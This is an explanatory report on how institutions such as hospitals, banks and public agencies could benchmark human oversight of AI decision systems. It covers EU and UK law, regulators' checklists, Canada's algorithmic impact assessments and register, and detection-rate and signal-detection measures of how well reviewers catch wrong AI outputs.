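# Benchmarking human oversight of AI decision systems across institutions and sectors

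## What human oversight is and what a benchmark of it would compare

Human oversight of AI is the assigned human activity of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the harm it may do. Hospitals, banks and public bodies rely on it where software makes or recommends decisions about people, and European Union law will require it for many of those uses from the end of 2027. A benchmark of human oversight would compare institutions on a common measure with a common reference point, such as the share of wrong AI outputs that their reviewers catch. (AI researchers mostly use the word "benchmark" for a set of test questions that they give to a model, which is a different thing.)

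Software that scans patient records alerts a hospital clinician that one of her patients is at high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She can start treatment, or she can examine the patient, conclude that the software is wrong and dismiss the alert. In a bank, a loan officer opens an application and finds a credit score below the bank's cut-off, with a recommendation to refuse. He can refuse, or he can read the file, notice that the score counts a debt the applicant has already repaid, and approve the loan.

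The clinician and the loan officer are both overseers because each reviews an AI output and can accept, change or reject it. An override is a human decision that departs from the AI system's output, as when the clinician dismisses the alert or the loan officer approves the loan. An override can be wrong, since the patient may turn out to have sepsis and the borrower may default. It can also be hard to see. Raising no alarm about a patient is also an output, and a clinician who treats that patient for sepsis anyway has overridden the software without clicking on anything.

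### A working definition

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) aims to give the field a common definition of human oversight. It followed a week-long seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, and its twenty authors come from computer science, psychology, philosophy, law and neighbouring fields. The paper defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

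"Deliberate" means that an organisation has to designate people for the job, train them and give them a place in its structure. A nurse who happens to notice a bad alert may save a life, but this does not count as oversight under this definition because the hospital did not arrange it. Overseers cannot be identified by job title alone, because one person can combine that role with others. A radiologist who reads scans with a diagnostic tool is its user, and when she overrides a wrong finding she is also its overseer. The clinician and the loan officer also have both roles, so anyone counting their oversight has to separate it from their ordinary work.

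Gaube and colleagues list three conditions for successful monitoring: the relevant information must be available, the overseer must notice it, and the overseer must interpret it correctly. For intervention, they add that the overseer must be able to act and that a workable action must exist. If the loan officer's screen shows only the score and not the debts behind it, he will miss the repaid debt however careful he is. A poor benchmark result could therefore reflect a bad interface or an impossible workload as easily as an inattentive overseer.

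The same framework distinguishes three increasingly demanding forms of effectiveness. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, a person identifies inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, people correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, well enough that person and system together do better than either would separately. How a benchmark ranks people depends heavily on which form it measures. One that counted only caught errors would give the top rank to a loan officer who approved every applicant the model recommended refusing. He would catch every wrong refusal, but he would also lend to everyone the model had correctly turned down.

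### Three layers of oversight

The clinician at the bedside is only part of the arrangement. Gaube and colleagues argue that effective oversight often needs at least three layers.

Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they cause harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on a patient. The clinician and the loan officer both work at this layer. Systemic oversight deals with patterns over many cases. A system designer may watch for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, and eventually retrain the model. An analyst at a bank might check whether the score treats groups of applicants fairly, which can't be judged from a single application. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations, as when a hospital's compliance officer orders retraining in response to patient reports.

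Information passes between the layers. A radiologist can override one finding and also report that the tool keeps making the same mistake. A governance committee may then restrict the tool to certain patient groups, or a clinical lead may suspend it.

This complicates any comparison between institutions. Suppose that one bank's analysts find the fault that makes the system count repaid debts and fix it within a week, while a second bank leaves its loan officers to correct the fault application by application. The second bank will record far more overrides, and its loan officers may be excellent, but the first bank has the better oversight. A benchmark therefore has to state which layer it covers. The real-time layer is the easiest to start with, since its decisions are separate and countable. Another reason to start there is that a person can still step in before the output takes effect.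 For that reason, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, treats this stage as potentially the most consequential.

### Structural measures, performance measures and outcomes

Even at one layer, an institution can report different kinds of evidence. Structural measures describe the training, authority, time and written procedures the institution has in place. Performance measures describe what overseers do with AI outputs, such as how many wrong ones they catch. Final outcomes are what happens to people afterwards, such as whether a patient survives or a borrower repays.

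Structural measures are easy to collect, and a regulator can use them to find oversight that could not work. The EDPS gives the example of the algorithm that England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the external advisory group that Ofqual had set up had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Asking what authority the group had would have exposed this gap. A borrower can use the same kind of information to learn whether anyone at the bank has the power to reverse a refusal.

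But people with the authority to overrule a system may not use it. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but, according to the EDPS, frequently followed the tool's recommendation. The EDPS presents this as automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output. Frequent agreement alone is weak evidence of automation bias, because officers ought to agree with a tool that is usually right. Stronger evidence would have to show how officers responded when the tool was wrong.

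A performance measure can show differences in oversight that structural records do not. Two hospitals might buy the same sepsis software and give their clinicians the same training and authority. If each hospital received 100 false alerts in a month, clinicians at one might dismiss 80 of them and clinicians at the other 30. The structural records would be identical, and a board that saw only those would have no reason to worry. Besides the figures for false alerts, the board would need to know how many correct alerts the clinicians dismissed, because clinicians who dismissed every alert would dismiss all the false ones too. A borrower could use comparable figures for banks to learn how likely it is that a wrong refusal will be caught, but not whether her own refusal was wrong.

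Overseers' performance is difficult to measure. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts simple checklists with empirical tests in which overseers monitor a system for a set period and researchers record whether the overseers detect and accurately override its errors. Such tests need people who know how to run user studies. The results may not carry over from one setting to another, and it is unclear how often an institution should repeat the tests after a software update or a change of staff.

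Preventing harm is the purpose of oversight, but outcomes alone do not show how good the oversight is. Deaths in a hospital, for example, also depend on how ill the patients were, how good the software is and how well the treatment works. A hospital with excellent software and inattentive clinicians could have better outcomes than one with poor software and vigilant clinicians. One way to isolate the human contribution is to compare how a system performs with and without oversight. The Dagstuhl seminar report *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, includes this among its proposed metrics. The comparison requires a case-by-case record of what the AI system produced and what the overseer then did, so it still depends on measuring the overseer's performance.

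### Legal duties without a number

The EU's AI Act gives regulators a reason to want such evidence. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, current to 27 July 2026, the people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret outputs correctly, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. Oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Separate provisions cover logging and the competence and training of the people an institution assigns.

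Article 14 does not state how many errors an overseer must catch. One reason to leave the number out is that a miss rate that is tolerable for sepsis alerts may not be tolerable for loan refusals. Participants in the Dagstuhl seminar also concluded that any threshold of "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgment. But omitting the number creates uncertainty, and Langer and colleagues warn in their paper on compliance testing that, without concrete standards, institutions could present almost any arrangement as compliant and justify it afterward as the best possible option.

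The oversight duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. The start date for stand-alone high-risk uses, which include credit scoring, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The start date for AI embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley lists medical devices among these products. If the sepsis software falls in this second group, the loan officer's bank will face the duties eight months before the clinician's hospital does.

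A system that was on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which providers and public authorities must bring into line by 2 August 2030. A private bank that keeps an unchanged scoring model could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years, and its compliance files would then be no use for comparison.

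Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that an organisation takes by automated means alone. In practice, its application depends largely on whether a person was meaningfully involved, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining automated decision-making*. Rijo also links an €825 million fine on Uber to this article. Courts have had to decide how the rule applies to credit scores. The United Kingdom has its own version, and revised rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Leiu (2026) in *Automated decision-making*. The law firm Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* explains that the UK rules do not cover a decision that a person reviews and has discretion to change, but they do cover one that a person merely rubber-stamps.

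A bank benefits from being able to claim that its loan officers really review refusals. An outsider who reads the bank's written procedure can't tell whether the loan officer studies each file or clicks "refuse" every time. The EDPS, which offers its paper as practical analysis and not as legal interpretation, argues that when an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the process becomes equivalent to an automated one. Catch rates would be direct evidence of whether this is happening, which a written policy is not.

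Regulators have reason so far to doubt that human oversight is applied consistently. A draft impact assessment from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), refers to evidence that meaningful human involvement is implemented inconsistently (ICO, 2026). The ICO also engaged with more than 30 employers about automated recruitment tools and found that employers often relied solely on the tools, without effective human oversight, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. This finding covers one sector and a small group of employers, and "often" is not a rate that can be compared with a figure from a hospital.

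### What exists so far

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public benchmark that compares how well overseers catch wrong AI outputs across sectors. The parts that exist are mostly conceptual. Gaube and colleagues define oversight, describe its layers and provide a template for documenting it, but they list methods for evaluating its effectiveness among the open challenges. The Dagstuhl seminar report by Langer and colleagues proposes metrics for organisations (such as documentation and costs), for overseers (knowledge, motivation, cognitive load), for AI systems and for the tools that support oversight. It gives no reference values for these metrics, and it mentions a software toolkit for making oversight testable, but only as a planned activity.

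Some of the delay comes from disagreement about what to standardise. In the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), which records a workshop, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, said that measurement has to be consistent enough to compare organisations but flexible enough to suit each context and to change as understanding improves. For example, a hospital could measure the time from alert to treatment, but that measure doesn't apply to a bank. Both could, in principle, measure whether a wrong output was caught.

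The web page *Benchmarks*, from a service named HAL, shows what a published comparison might look like. It lists average readiness scores out of 40 by sector: 31 for financial services, 28 for healthcare and 26 for the public sector. Readiness scores are closer to structural measures than to measures of performance. These scores are also modelled. The site's operators state that they are "not measured data" and plan to replace them with real, anonymised figures once enough organisations have submitted theirs.

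## Checklists, registers and surveys of oversight arrangements

The easiest way to compare how organisations oversee their AI systems is to ask what arrangements they have. Regulators have mostly started this way, using checklists, scored questionnaires and public registers. The answers can show that one hospital's oversight works better than another's only if good arrangements reliably lead overseers to catch more errors.

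### The EDPS checklist

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, has about 40 items that an EU institution can tick to judge how mature its oversight is. It builds on a 2025 EDPS paper on why oversight fails. Some items apply to any system that affects individuals, and others apply only where staff have the authority to disregard the system's decisions or suspend it. The EDPS offers the list as a self-assessment for finding gaps and states that it is "not designed to be used as a formal compliance assessment tool".

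Several of the items concern measurement, but a tick against one shows only that a practice exists, which is not enough to compare institutions.

| Item in the EDPS checklist | What a comparison would also need |
|---|---|
| Indicators such as error detection rate and override frequency | The values, and how the institution calculated them |
| A maximum workload for each shift | The number of cases, their difficulty and the time spent on each |
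| Regular tests with injected anomalies | How hard the anomalies were to spot, and how many the overseers caught |
| A record of every override | A record of the outputs that overseers accepted |
| Audits of a sample of decision logs | The size of the sample, and how many errors the auditors found |
| Agreement rates between overseers | The rates, and whether the overseers judged independently |
| Average reaction time | The times, together with how often the reaction was right |

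Suppose loan officers at one bank catch 90% of wrong refusals and those at another catch 20%. Both banks can tick the first item because the EDPS sets no target. It also gives no formula, so one bank might count only the errors that customers complained about, while the other counted every error its auditors found. Override frequency is even harder to interpret because it includes both justified and mistaken overrides. The EDPS treats frequent intervention as a warning about the software. If a system needs frequent intervention to work correctly, it should not go into production until the institution has fixed the underlying problem.

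The workload items have a similar weakness. The EDPS recommends a maximum quota for each shift, no other duties during oversight work, and rest periods for people who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. But a bank could meet the quota item by allowing a loan officer up to 400 applications in an eight-hour shift, which would leave 72 seconds for each.

A complete record of overrides is useful, but it covers only the cases in which the loan officer disagreed with the score. It omits the wrong refusals that he accepted. An audit of sampled decisions can find these if the sample includes refusals. The EDPS suggests a defined sampling rate, such as 10% of the logs, and a mixture of positive and negative outcomes.

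Even a 10% sample may be too small to measure detection well. If a bank reviews 5,000 applications a month and 2% of the outputs are wrong, the sample will contain about ten wrong outputs. If loan officers caught six of the ten, auditors could not rule out a true detection rate as low as 30% or as high as 80%. The bank would have to combine many months of samples before it could compare its detection rate with another bank's.

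The item on injected anomalies comes closest to measuring performance. The institution regularly shows its overseers known anomalies and records how accurately and quickly they respond, provided that this does not harm anyone or make the overseers worse at their job. Another item is a periodic test in which overseers decide without the system's help. An institution that does both already has results that would interest an outsider. The checklist has no place to record them, but a benchmark could collect them.

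The Dutch Data Protection Authority tried open questions instead of tick-boxes in its consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). It asks how often overseers go against an algorithm, how much time they usually have, how many cases they assess each day and whether they must meet a daily minimum. Two banks could compare their numerical answers. The regulator suggests monitoring rejections as a starting point for further investigation. It also proposes "mystery shopping", in which the organisation deliberately introduces misleading data or outputs to see whether overseers notice. It insists that the draft is not a checklist, because not every question suits every process. The regulator has since issued guidelines on the subject, according to a Dutch government notice, Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

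An example in the Dutch draft shows how recording overrides can discourage them. Poland's public employment services told staff in a handbook for a new profiling algorithm that the system recorded every change they made, including corrections to data. A trainer warned them not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely overrode the algorithm. The employment services could have ticked the EDPS item on recording overrides, even though the recording was part of the reason staff made so few. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concludes that monitoring can make overseers less willing to question an algorithm, and that the effect depends largely on how an organisation carries it out and explains it to staff.

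### A template for describing oversight

A written description can record more than a ticked box on a checklist. Gaube and colleagues provide a template for one, intended for developers, organisations that use AI, auditors, regulators and researchers. The person completing it starts with the task, the AI system, its users and the organisation around them. For each relevant layer of oversight, they then describe what the overseers should achieve, which tools they have, and what competence and authority they need. The last part covers how the overseers monitor the system, assess risk, decide and intervene.

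The paper fills in the template for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring example, applicants record video answers to interview questions. Software transcribes the answers, and a second module, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, scores each person's fit from 0 to 100%. Poor sound leads to transcription errors, which are worse for applicants whose first language is not English and can lower their scores.

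In the completed form, a hiring manager checks sound quality and transcription errors for each applicant, using a warning tool. If the score looks unreliable, the manager can ignore it and assess the applicant independently. A technician watches for shifts in the scores of different groups, and compliance officers decide whether reported problems are matters of fairness. The technician and the compliance officers can both stop the scoring module.

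Filling in the form revealed a risk that nobody would feel responsible. In their discussion, Gaube and colleagues describe this as a diffusion of responsibility across two formally designated overseers, although the form lists three oversight roles. For example, the manager might assume that the technician would notice if the software kept marking down non-native speakers, while the technician, who sees only group averages, might assume that the manager was correcting individual scores. Gaube and colleagues propose defining roles and accountability more clearly, which an organisation can do before anyone has been harmed and without running an experiment.

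The form doesn't specify a transcription error rate at which the manager must set the score aside, and leaves that decision to each overseer's training, duties and discretion. Overseers document their work by reporting to the other layers, so there is no case-by-case record for counting how many bad scores the manager caught. The form does mention that problems may go undetected because there are many applicants and little time.

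A more general problem with using the template to compare institutions is its flexibility. Gaube and colleagues invite users to add, change or omit points, and they deliberately left their own four examples inconsistent in detail and in the layers they cover. This flexibility helps a hospital think through its own arrangements, but if one hospital describes its escalation procedure and another doesn't, a reader can't tell whether the second has no procedure or omitted it from the description.

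### Canada's impact assessment

A standard questionnaire with fixed questions and points avoids that problem. Canada's federal government has had one since April 2019. Departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment at the start of an automated decision project and again before the system goes into production, and they must publish the final results.

The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. If a project earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, its risk score falls by 15%. The result places the project in one of four impact levels, and the rules require more human involvement at higher levels. Because the score measures a project's risk, a system that nobody oversees can still score low.

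Human intervention is a small part of the Algorithmic Impact Assessment questionnaire, whose mitigation questions also cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2024) includes a question about whether there is a process "to log the instances when overrides were performed". An outsider could learn from the answer that a log exists, but not how many overrides it contains or whether they were right.

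Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* uses an older version of the questionnaire to assess a system for unemployment benefits. New information about a claim can require the department to recalculate the benefit, and about 300,000 such cases arise in a normal year. The system predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department closes the cases in which it expects no change so that officers can concentrate on the others.

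The project is at the lowest impact level, where a system may decide without direct human involvement and the rules require no training. Even so, the department answered that people can override the system, which earned two points, and that it logs overrides, which earned one. It also answered that the audit trail does not identify an authorised decision-maker and that there is no mechanism for collecting user feedback.

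The department says the worst outcome is that the system wrongly predicts no change for someone who is owed a higher benefit. It puts the model's accuracy on claims with no change at 90%. If this means that 90% of the model's no-change predictions are right, then one in ten of the closed cases should have led to a change. If it means that the model finds 90% of the cases that need no change, the number of wrongly closed cases can't be worked out from the figure. The safeguards include a recalculation whenever a claimant makes an inquiry and random manual checks of no-change cases. The document omits the number of checks and the errors they uncovered, which would be its most useful evidence about human oversight.

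Some of the written answers add little. The department used the same paragraph about reducing the backlog to answer six different questions, including why the effects on people's rights would be small. A standard form guarantees that everyone answers the same questions, but not that their answers are informative.

The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) reports that Canadian officials have repeatedly revised the questionnaire's criteria, requirements and scoring. A change in a department's score between two assessments could therefore come from the revised scoring.

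### What a public register leaves out

Assessments are useful to outsiders only if departments publish them. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which only 4% of 303 automated government tools in Canada, or about 12, had a publicly available assessment. The percentage alone doesn't show how many of the 303 legally needed one, but 12 or so assessments are far too few to compare departments.

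Canada also has a register with much wider coverage, which the government released in November 2025. Das and colleagues analysed all 409 systems in it. Each entry has fields for details such as the system's purpose, users, developer, data sources and results. About 86% of the systems are for government employees, so what happens to an output usually depends on the employee who receives it.

The entries contain little about that employee. Das and colleagues found that departments rarely explained how they train staff to interpret outputs or recognise failures. One system at the border agency matches names across datasets, ranks the matches and raises security flags. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Its entry has almost nothing on how officers review the flags, and doesn't make clear whether they must screen a flagged traveller or are only advised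 to. According to the entry for another security screening system, people make the final decisions. This is reassuring only if they sometimes disagree with the system, and the register has no figures on how often they do.

Das and colleagues studied the register entries, not how departments oversee their systems in practice. The border agency may train its officers thoroughly without mentioning it, so an entry with little detail is evidence of poor disclosure but only weak evidence of poor oversight. A ranking based on the register would mostly reflect how much each department chose to write. It would also miss many federal organisations, because only 42 of more than 200 appear in the register. There is no entry under the name Chinook, a widely criticised tool that immigration officials use to process visa applications.

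Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to publish such registers, and other governments are building them. Das and colleagues argue that registers generally are likely to have the same omissions built in. They examined only Canada's, though, and a different design could fix part of the problem. If every entry had to include the number of outputs that people reviewed last year and the number they overrode, readers would at least know where human review was taking place.

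### Whether good arrangements produce good oversight

All of these instruments rest on the assumption that people who have the right authority, training and information will catch errors. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan tested this assumption against the research on how people use algorithms. Green also reviewed 41 laws, guidance documents and other official texts from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress that a human decision-maker must keep discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

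None of the seven precisely defines "meaningful". Green finds three ideas in them: the overseer can disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works, and considers all relevant information without depending on the algorithm. These are close to what the EDPS covers under authority, explanations and training against automation bias.

Green argues that such conditions are often hard to achieve or do little good. Police officers in London who were supposed to check the matches of a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the true rate. They were under no obligation to accept a match, but they greatly overestimated the system's credibility. Courts in several US jurisdictions would have met a checklist's requirement for override authority, but their judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and detention rates rose. A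 higher detention rate doesn't prove that any particular override was wrong, but judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

However, Green cites a study of a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. He regards such results as exceptions and concludes that the vast majority of research shows people to be unreliable overseers. Still, institutions do differ, since staff in Allegheny County corrected many errors while police officers in London trusted too many false matches. Both groups had the formal power to override, so it matters which other arrangements explain the difference.

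Green also worries that when governments rely on these policies, the presence of a human reviewer can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets vendors and agencies blame frontline staff for its mistakes. A published score for oversight arrangements could make this worse by giving weak ones an official-looking grade. Green would require an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to show empirical support for its proposed form of oversight and to obtain public review and approval of that justification.

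Langer and colleagues raise a similar doubt about documentary evidence in their position paper on compliance testing. They imagine checklist items taken directly from the AI Act: the overseer knows about the tendency to overtrust AI, has received adequate training, and has a stop button. A bank could truthfully tick all three for a loan officer who has never questioned a score. More detailed items, such as required skills or a limit on the time spent on oversight, would rule out some bad arrangements. But such a list has no natural end, and every new item would still describe the conditions of the officer's work instead of its results.

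Testing the loan officer directly would answer the question, but Langer and colleagues acknowledge that it is costly and requires expert researchers. They also point out that the demands of oversight vary greatly. Someone who supervises an autonomous vehicle needs to stay alert for long periods, while someone who reviews credit decisions may need training in ethical reasoning. Reaching reliable conclusions about a single design choice, such as how to explain a score to its overseer, may take several studies. Where the law aims for fairness, people disagree about what a fair output is, so testers may have no agreed answer to test against.

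The proposed solution combines checklists with empirical tests. An auditor would begin with the checklist and run a test only if the results were not clear enough. This would save money, but it leaves a serious gap, because an institution that ticks every box has a clear result and would not be tested. Critics of checklists worry about this very case, in which a bank ticks every box but has a passive loan officer. A regulator could close the gap by also testing some institutions at random, including those with perfect answers. If it supervised 200 banks and tested ten a year, most would avoid the cost of a test in any given year, but any of them could be selected.

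Standards bodies may settle how much testing the AI Act requires. When Langer and colleagues wrote in 2025, the European organisations CEN and CENELEC were developing a Trustworthiness Framework, and ISO and IEC had a committee draft, ISO/IEC CD 42105. Langer and colleagues expected both documents to inform how auditors check human oversight. How well institutions can be compared will depend largely on whether the final standards require organisations to report results, such as the number of injected errors that overseers caught, or only to confirm that a procedure exists.

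No published study appears to have compared oversight arrangements across many institutions with the share of errors that their overseers catch, and such evidence would help resolve the dispute. Researchers could ask 40 hospitals that use the same sepsis software to complete the EDPS checklist, then give clinicians at each hospital the same set of cases with known errors. If clinicians caught many more errors at hospitals with workload limits, a regulator would have good grounds to use those limits as a cheap substitute for testing. If override authority made no difference, the regulator could drop it from any score.

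In such a study, differences in error detection might not be due to the workload limits, because hospitals that set limits may also be richer and employ more experienced clinicians. A stronger design would introduce the limits at some hospitals before others, in random order, and compare the results. Either design would first need a measure of error detection that is comparable across hospitals.

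## Measuring how well people catch wrong AI outputs

Any measure of error detection depends on whether each reviewed AI output was right and whether the overseer accepted or overrode it. Learning which outputs were wrong can take months and is sometimes impossible, but the measures are easiest to explain if we assume we already know.

### The two-by-two table

Every reviewed decision falls into one of four cells.

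| | Overseer overrides | Overseer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **AI output wrong** | Error caught | Error missed |
| **AI output right** | Correct output wrongly overridden | Correct output left alone |

The AI error rate (e) describes the software and is the share of reviewed outputs that are wrong. Two other rates describe the overseers. The detection rate (h) is the share of wrong outputs that they override, and the false override rate (f) is the share of correct outputs that they override.

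These three rates determine the override rate (r), the share of all reviewed outputs that overseers override. Wrong outputs make up a share e of the total, and overseers override a share h of them, which contributes e·h. Correct outputs make up the remaining 1 − e, and overseers override a share f of those. Adding the two gives:

r = e·h + (1 − e)·f

In a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant a loan, overriding a wrong output corrects it because there is only one other answer. The errors left after review are the ones that overseers missed and the ones that they introduced:

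final error rate = e·(1 − h) + (1 − e)·f

Without review, the error rate would be e. Subtracting e from the final error rate gives the change due to review, (1 − e)·f − e·h. Review therefore lowers the error rate only when e·h is greater than (1 − e)·f, that is, when overseers catch more errors than they introduce.

### Two institutions with the same override rate

Suppose that institutions A and B each review 1,000 loan recommendations.

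| Per 1,000 decisions | Institution A | Institution B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI outputs | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs caught | 40 | 10 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overridden | 10 | 40 |
| Total overrides | 50 | 50 |
| Errors after review | 70 | 50 |
| AI error rate (e) | 10% | 2% |
| Detection rate (h) | 40% | 50% |
| False override rate (f) | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Override rate (r) | 5% | 5% |

Both institutions override 5% of outputs, but review reduces errors from 100 to 70 in A and increases them from 20 to 50 in B. A regulator who saw only the override rates would think the two were alike. One who saw only the detection rates, or only the final error rates, would rank B first, even though B would make fewer errors without review.

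Swapping the overseers shows how much depends on the software. If A's overseers moved to B and kept their rates, they would catch 8 of B's 20 wrong outputs and wrongly override about 11 correct ones, so errors would still rise, from 20 to 23. B's overseers, working at A, would bring errors down from 100 to about 87. Accurate software is hard to improve on because it leaves few errors to catch and many correct outputs to spoil. At B's error rate, overseers have to be more than 49 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one before review pays off, while at A's error rate 9 times is enough. (In practice the rates might not survive the move, since people may pay less attention when errors are rare.)

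*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading correction rates together with reviews of individual cases. Such reviews would show that 40 of A's 50 overrides were right, but only 10 of B's were.

Reporting h and f separately can also change how an experiment is interpreted. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), there was no sign that adding written explanations to AI advice helped people catch errors. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be chance. Explanations did raise the share of cases in which people relied on the advice appropriately, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, which would look like better oversight if reported alone.

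The detection rate also groups overseers who miss an error with those who notice it but lack the authority to correct it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, say an effective overseer needs power, knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. A loan officer who spots a wrong refusal but lacks permission to approve the loan counts as having missed the error, just like one who never opened the file. If the institution also recorded when officers flagged a problem, it could tell these two cases apart.

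### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory describes how people decide whether something is present, such as a faint sound or a tumour on a scan. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to overseers trying to detect errors in AI outputs. The theory separates sensitivity, or how well someone can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, from response bias, or how readily they report an error on given evidence.

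Suppose a loan officer privately scores each AI recommendation by how wrong it looks. Wrong recommendations score higher on average, but the scores overlap because some correct recommendations look odd and some wrong ones look fine. He overrides any recommendation that scores above a threshold. If he lowers the threshold, he will catch more errors but also override more correct recommendations. To catch more errors and override fewer correct recommendations, he has to get better at telling the two apart, perhaps with training or more complete loan files.

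The basic model assumes that the scores in each group follow a bell curve and that both curves have the same width. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations (*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, 2019). A d′ of 0 means that the overseer can't tell wrong outputs from correct ones.

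An institution can work out d′ from h and f. Overseers in A override 1.1% of correct outputs. The top 1.1% of a bell curve starts 2.29 standard deviations above its centre, so their threshold lies that far above the average correct output. They also override 40% of wrong outputs, which puts the same threshold 0.25 above the average wrong output. The two centres are therefore about 2.0 apart. In B, the threshold lies 1.74 above the average correct output and exactly at the average wrong one, so d′ is about 1.7. If z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it, the formulas are:

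d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½ × [z(h) + z(f)]

The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the two centres. A higher value means the overseer wants more evidence before intervening. It is about 1.3 in A and 0.9 in B, so A's overseers are more reluctant to intervene, although they are also somewhat better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

Accuracy figures can hide a change in how much evidence people need before they say yes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people in the UK whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation from the system accepted a theme on less evidence than people who worked alone. People who could use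 the system only to explore the evidence, without a recommendation, behaved much like those without AI. The experiment measured how much evidence people needed to say a theme was present, not how much they needed to override the AI, so it bears on oversight only indirectly. Knowing more about the task did not prevent the shift, but the participants were all laypeople, and radiologists or loan officers might respond differently.

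One practical problem with d′ is that z is infinite when an overseer catches every error or none. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) are designing a test of how well people work with an AI assistant. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, they use a standard correction that adds half a case to the number of errors caught and one to the total number of errors. An overseer who catches five errors out of five then has a detection rate of 5.5/6, or 92%.

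Pooling overseers' results before calculating d′ can understate how well they distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones. Suppose two overseers at a bank each have a d′ of 2, but one overrides half of all correct outputs and the other only 2%. If they review equal numbers of cases and the bank combines their results, the pooled d′ is about 1.3. The bank should instead calculate d′ for each overseer and average the values. Otherwise, its figure will partly measure how much its staff disagree about when to intervene.

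All these measures depend on what counts as wrong. Langer, Baum and Schlicker extend the approach to unfair outputs, and note that someone must then choose a standard of fairness. For example, a loan officer might override a refusal when the system accurately predicted default but relied on the applicant's postcode. This is a false override if only accuracy counts, but a caught error if the standard forbids using postcodes.

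### Unequal harms

The final error rate treats all mistakes alike, which is rarely reasonable. An institution can give one weight to accepting a wrong output and another to overriding a correct one. Review then reduces harm when:

(harm of accepting a wrong output) × e·h > (harm of overriding a correct output) × (1 − e)·f

In B, overseers catch 10 errors and introduce 40, so review is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong output is more than four times as harmful as overriding a correct one. If it is five times as harmful, total harm falls from 100 units to 90, even though the number of errors more than doubles.

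The weights also affect where the threshold ought to be. Peh and colleagues give a formula for the best threshold, which has a simple form if only mistakes carry a cost. An overseer should intervene when the evidence she sees is at least β times as common among wrong outputs as among correct ones, where:

β = (1 − e)/e × (harm of overriding a correct output)/(harm of accepting a wrong output)

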